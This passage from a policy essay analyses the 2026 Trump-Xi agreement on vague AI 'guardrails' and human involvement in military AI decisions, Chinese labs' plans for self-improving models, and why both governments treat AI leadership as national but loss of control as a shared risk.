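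Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays the Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, a Bulgarian summary of the same account, adds that Trump wanted wider cooperation on farm products, energy and AI, and that the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

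The US government had not yet published its own record when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, so the American account comes from interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". When asked what "minimum" meant, he said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

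Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most concrete version the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first commitment would rule out an automatic missile defence that fires before anyone can react, while the second would allow it. The second would also allow much of the warfare Chen Hanghui imagined in 2016, in which commanders approve an operation and machines fight it. 24 Chasa's summary of the Chinese account mentions human control in general but no military commitment.

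Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and competition. He said American companies had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On 16 November, the Commerce Department had again restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

### Chinese laboratories on self-improvement

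Chinese developers talk about recursive self-improvement more plainly than their government does. Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, told an audience of policymakers and investors in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo already saw a practical path to it.

In July, Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), told employees that the company would spend two years on AI systems that can improve themselves and invest heavily in understanding how AI makes decisions. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

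jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, they may expect the returns on self-improvement to diminish, as in Chalmers's example of gains that halve with each generation. They may also have given little thought to what comes after AGI. Some engineers told the *Journal* that an existential threat seems distant while they are still months or more behind the Americans.

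These plans complicate the sharp contrast that Di Dongsheng, a Chinese political economist, draws between the two countries in *China's AI Strategy*. He describes the United States as seeking "the singularity", the moment when machines transcend human abilities, and China as putting AI to practical use. His description fits much Chinese policy, but it fits Z.ai and DeepSeek poorly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that general intelligence was the only problem worth solving, according to leaked minutes described in ChinaTalk's *10 Takeaways from Q3*.

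Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, has a fear similar to Aschenbrenner's, but about a company winning. In the blog post translated in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he worries that Anthropic could control the most advanced AI forever, and says he works on open models partly to prevent this. He also writes that stopping would be pointless because other companies would carry on.

### Why both governments say both things

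The table sorts the main statements by what they treat as one country's concern and what they treat as everyone's.

| Statement | National | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Trump in Shenzhen | American leadership in SI | Prosperity from SI |
| Bessent on the Shenzhen meeting | The lead of American companies | People's involvement in military decisions |
| Xi in July | Security, though no country's should come before others' | Human control of AI |
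| China's 2025 framework, on future AI | — | AI competing with humanity for control |
| Chen Yixin | Party rule, infrastructure, data, the military | — |
| *Qiushi*, May | AI as a strategic question for China | — |
| *Qiushi*, November | — | Human survival |

In these statements, both governments treat leadership, security and industry as national concerns and losing control of AI as a mostly shared risk. They could hold both views out of prudence, since a country can reasonably fear a rival's AI and its own at the same time. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei's version of this position, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. A bigger lead would then give them more time for safety.

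Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. The same reasoning gives China no reason to slow down, because it has no lead to give up. If the leader waits until its lead is larger and the follower waits until it has caught up, neither will ever slow down, even if both are sincere about the danger.

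China's promise to cooperate on safety could also be a bargaining move. China wants fewer restrictions on chips, and The Straits Times describes Xi's warmth towards Trump as an attempt to contain that dispute. Such a promise is easy to make and improves relations. Many Chinese researchers have concluded that American safety warnings are a way of holding China back. Bargaining would explain why the guardrails are so vague. It doesn't easily explain why a 2025 document that China's regulator wrote for the country's own AI industry discusses AI competing with humanity for control.

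Some of Trump's language looks inconsistent. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that on the day he agreed to guardrails, he also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that SI has "some bad elements" and that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" it. Guardrails are a form of control, but he may have meant only that he would accept a deal with Xi and not rules from an international body.

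Different offices also have different jobs. China's regulator writes about risk, its security minister about enemies and its foreign ministry about American motives. In the US, Bessent had publicly disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he played this down after the summit. Much of the apparent contradiction probably arises because officials don't have to reconcile their statements until they must make a decision that requires them to choose. They didn't have to choose at the Shenzhen meeting, because nothing either side reported would require its companies to delay a model or give up a lead.
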